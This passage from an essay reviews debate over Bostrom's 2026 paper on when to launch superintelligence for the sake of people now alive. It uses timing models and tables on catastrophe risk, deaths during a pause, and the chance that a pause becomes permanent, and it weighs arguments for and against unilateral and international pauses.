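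Kulveit also pointed out that a count of life-years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children, the survival of the world, and perhaps living in a world they understand. Häggström imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to ridicule the question rather than name a figure, whether 95% or 1%. Häggström considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what they really want, and he rejects that reply when everyone could die as a result.

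Bostrom replied that love for children and love for parents support opposite conclusions. AI might also help people understand the world by explaining it better, and most people already use devices they don't understand. But he conceded that the wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis, which he had put off.

That concession matters because even a view that counts only existing people could give weight to this wish, since existing people have it. The wish wouldn't need to be strong. Giving up a tenth of life expectancy for future generations is enough to lengthen the best wait from eight months to 11 years.

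Bostrom argues that governments act more as if only their present citizens mattered than as if every possible future person did. They spend far more on today's population than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change, and they leave large debts to their successors. A study by Schubert and colleagues found that people don't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

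Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He expected that a politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they would otherwise live happily until they died. His distinction is a good one, and neither government spending nor the Schubert study shows that people would refuse to give up even a tenth of their own future to prevent extinction.

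Habryka also objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Suppose a medieval king's alchemists have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a treatment that lets everyone live 1,400 years, and everyone otherwise has 40 years left. The chance adds about 1.4 years to life expectancy, so by the "now or never" calculation the king should accept an extinction risk of up to 3.3%. If 50 generations in a row had each taken a 3% risk, humanity would have had only about a one-in-five chance of surviving to the present. Superintelligence may offer much better odds than alchemy, but this only makes the gamble better for the generation that takes it and doesn't explain why that generation may ignore all the others.

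### Publishing only one side of the analysis

Häggström thinks Bostrom's disclaimers let Bostrom recommend haste while denying that he has recommended anything. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this paper first, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before Bostrom publishes his promised analysis of the impersonal view. He especially worries that the paper will encourage Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

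Kulveit predicted that people would quote Bostrom's paper as a general argument for speed. Bostrom called this plausible and said the same was true of much of his other work. He pointed out that several of his earlier papers take the impersonal view, and asked whether they deserved the same criticism. Philosophers routinely work out what follows from a theory without endorsing it.

Bostrom has a good answer to the charge that he has hidden the other side, since he had already argued it in *Astronomical Waste*. But someone who reads only the 2026 paper won't learn how drastically the advice changes if future generations count. Habryka noted that the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is true only if they don't. Bostrom answered that the title already refers to "existing people". Habryka replied that existing people care about the future too, so readers can't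 tell from the title that the analysis leaves this concern out.

### Sacrificing some people for others

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the catastrophe probability can also represent the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. One reader objects on this basis that if a 97% chance of everyone dying is worth taking for 1,400-year lives, then by the same calculation it is worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live that long. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, but it at least leaves survivors who could have descendants. Anyone who gives future generations even a little weight should therefore think the first deal is worse still.

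Bostrom replied that he had never meant 97% as an acceptable risk. The reader answered that the objection also applies to the more complicated models. At a risk of 18.6%, the launch point in the basic timing model, the equivalent deal would kill about 1.5 billion people.

Bostrom gave two reasons for treating the deals differently. The first is that the certain deal produces very unequal outcomes, while in the gamble everyone lives or everyone dies. The gamble's equality is a real advantage, but it seems small compared with the loss of every future generation. The second is that killing people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are the same. This distinction fits a government that decides not to interfere, but it applies poorly to a company that builds the system and switches it on.

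### Deaths from delay and deaths from a launch

If killing differs morally from allowing deaths, that also affects the case against a pause. One of Bostrom's supporters on the forum wrote that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people, including the forum's readers and their parents, by delaying medical progress. The supporter also rejected any moral theory that treats everyone now alive as almost irrelevant compared with huge numbers of possible people.

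A critic replied that delaying a cure withholds a benefit rather than causing a harm. People sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure. The supporter answered that someone who dies because others blocked a cure is just as dead, whether or not we call the delay a harm. In his view, a government that stops AI companies from speeding up medicine is like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating.

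The example of a gunman stopping a surgeon shows that blocking a rescue can be much worse than failing to help, but the surgeon endangers only the patient. If the operation also had a one-in-five chance of blowing up the hospital, the gunman would be protecting everyone else in the building, and the patient would have a much weaker complaint. The supporter of speed admitted that his case depends largely on the risk being low.

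Dying from an AI launch or from disease during a pause is equally bad for the person who dies, but the two deaths differ in what others have done to that person. Someone killed by a launch might have had another 50 years and never agreed to risk them, while someone who dies during a pause has a disease that nobody gave them. This difference would matter much less if everyone freely accepted the risk of launching.

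You can build the difference into the timing formula by counting each death in a launch as *k* deaths from delay. To keep the formula simple, assume that nobody dies after a successful launch. In another year of waiting, a fraction *m*₀ of people die. The year also lowers the expected number of launch deaths, because the risk *p* falls by *r* × *p* and because the people who died that year are no longer there for the launch to kill. The best time to launch is when these balance:

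*m*₀ = *k* × *p* × (*m*₀ + *r*), so *p* = *m*₀/[*k*(*m*₀ + *r*)]

Doubling *k* therefore halves the risk at which to launch. The table uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year.

| A launch death counts as | Launch when the risk is | Wait | Chance of dying during the wait | Chance of dying in the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death from delay | 19.2% | 5 months | 1% | 19% |
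| 2 | 9.6% | 7 years | 16% | 8% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 16 years | 32% | 3% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 22 years | 43% | 1% |

Treating deaths caused by the launch as even modestly worse than deaths for lack of a cure delays the launch by years, and more people then die overall. When launch deaths count ten times as much, 44% of people die before they can benefit, compared with 20% when all deaths count equally. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to risk killing people would never launch, however small the risk and however many people died without a cure. Anyone who objects that killing is worse than letting die therefore also has to say roughly how much worse.

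### Unequal access, worse outcomes and other routes

The calculations assume that a successful launch gives everyone a long life. A reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the treatment. If they lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, which would justify almost no risk. Bostrom treats who would benefit as outside the scope of his paper.

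Some outcomes might also be worse than death. Another reader worried that powerful people would align a superintelligence to themselves and use it to dominate everyone else forever. Others doubted this, because people whose machines do everything better than humans have no economic need for servants. The reader replied that the powerful have often wanted to dominate others for its own sake. If a life under such domination would be as bad as a good life of the same length is good, each percentage point of this risk counts as much as two points of extinction risk. Ensuring that the AI obeys someone is therefore not enough to make its launch safe for everyone else.

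Several readers objected that medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom shows how a fall in death rates would change the best date, but doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. He replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees that possibility as a reason to pause late instead of early. He added that a long wait would expose existing people to dangers such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, even if humanity survived them. If people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, he thinks their own interests would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

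### How a pause could go wrong

Even if a perfect pause would help, an attempt to get one might make things worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, including these:

- The pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse to pause later when it would do more good.
- Developers move to less cooperative countries or work in secret. If the law exempts national security, the military takes over, with less openness and more interest in weapons.
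- Chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains new models. When the pause ends, AI advances in a sudden leap, and society has had no chance to adapt to systems in between.
- Governments build a strong system of control to enforce the pause, and the world becomes more totalitarian.
- Nobody pauses and no catastrophe follows, so people stop listening to those who warned of one.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent.

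On the forum, a supporter of a pause argued that most of the list describes pauses that fail. A successful pause would also stop work on better chips and algorithms, and would end only when the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. They added that governments control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. To them, the worry about pausing too early might have been reasonable in 2023 but seemed much less so in 2026.

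This reply makes the choice look easier than it is, because campaigners can't guarantee a successful pause and have to consider what happens if they don't get one. But a pause can fail without doing harm. A treaty that two countries secretly break might still slow everyone else down. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list, and he admits that a failed campaign could also have good effects, such as more money for safety research. The list is therefore useful for designing a pause, but it can't show that trying for one would do more harm than good.

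### Who should pause?

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause and most favours one in which the leading developer uses its lead to do extra safety work. This pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, which might take only a few months.

A government ban could last longer, but it brings more of the dangers Bostrom lists. He thinks a ban would be more likely to become permanent if it came from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopted it for practical reasons. Governments could instead allow launches that meet a safety standard, though a good standard might be hard to write.

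An international ban could keep countries from moving AI development into their armed forces, provided it had no military exemption and inspectors could enforce it. But it would stop development everywhere, so Bostrom considers it the kind of ban most likely to become permanent. He is more positive about a limited agreement. If the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, both could stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

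By November 2026, people worried about AI were arguing over whether companies should stop developing it on their own. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause, had criticised campaigns that focus on getting companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. This argument gives a company a reason to stop even if its rivals don't, and it fits the view that causing a death is much worse than failing to prevent one.

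Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional unilateral pause. A leading company would stop its research on making AI more capable, move those staff to safety work and products, and resume the research if other companies didn't follow its example. Like the pause Bostrom prefers, this one has a built-in limit. But it doesn't depend on a lead in the same way, because its purpose is to persuade competitors to stop too. Irving acknowledges that getting a company to agree could be hard, since it would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions.

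### Would a pause ever end?

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, an essay posted on LessWrong on 30 November, presents the case for going ahead. It argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom's paper contains almost the same line. According to wolajacy, AI progress now depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. Only the steady improvement of computer chips would then push AI forward.

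But an AI winter would only delay progress. If the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every two years, a tenfold fall in spending would set back the available computing power by about seven years. That would be very bad for an 80-year-old, but most people alive today would live through the delay.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt to AI development would last extremely long, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares those who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

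Bostrom worries that people might remember the launch but put it off again each time the new date arrives. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water.

The dispute is partly about how likely a pause is to become permanent, and the basic timing model can show how much that probability matters. The table assumes that a pause either ends on the best date or lasts forever, in which case everyone has 40 years left to live.

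| Starting risk | Life expectancy if launched now | After the best wait | Highest chance of a permanent halt worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,120 years | 1,121 years | 0.1% |
| 50% | 700 years | 910 years | 24% |
| 80% | 280 years | 820 years | 69% |

Someone who puts the risk at 80% should support a pause even if it would probably never end. At 20%, almost any chance that the pause becomes permanent is a reason not to start one. However, the result for 20% depends heavily on the model's high death rate. At the world's actual rate of 0.75% a year, people alive today who face a 20% risk could accept about an 8% chance of a permanent halt in exchange for a pause of the best length.

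Grace also argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding stopping AI too much. This is easy to defend on an impersonal view. If the risk from launching AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching now gives humanity a 50% chance of survival, while launching in 30 years gives it about 95%, even with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

Whether waiting is better for existing people depends on how many would die in the meantime. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, a 30-year wait gives a life expectancy of about 670 years, slightly worse than the 700 from launching at once, so stopping for too long would be as serious a mistake as not stopping. At the actual death rate, the same wait gives about 1,120 years. Ageing would lower that figure somewhat, but waiting would still be much better than launching at once. If the risk starts at 20% instead, waiting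 30 years and launching at once are about equally good.
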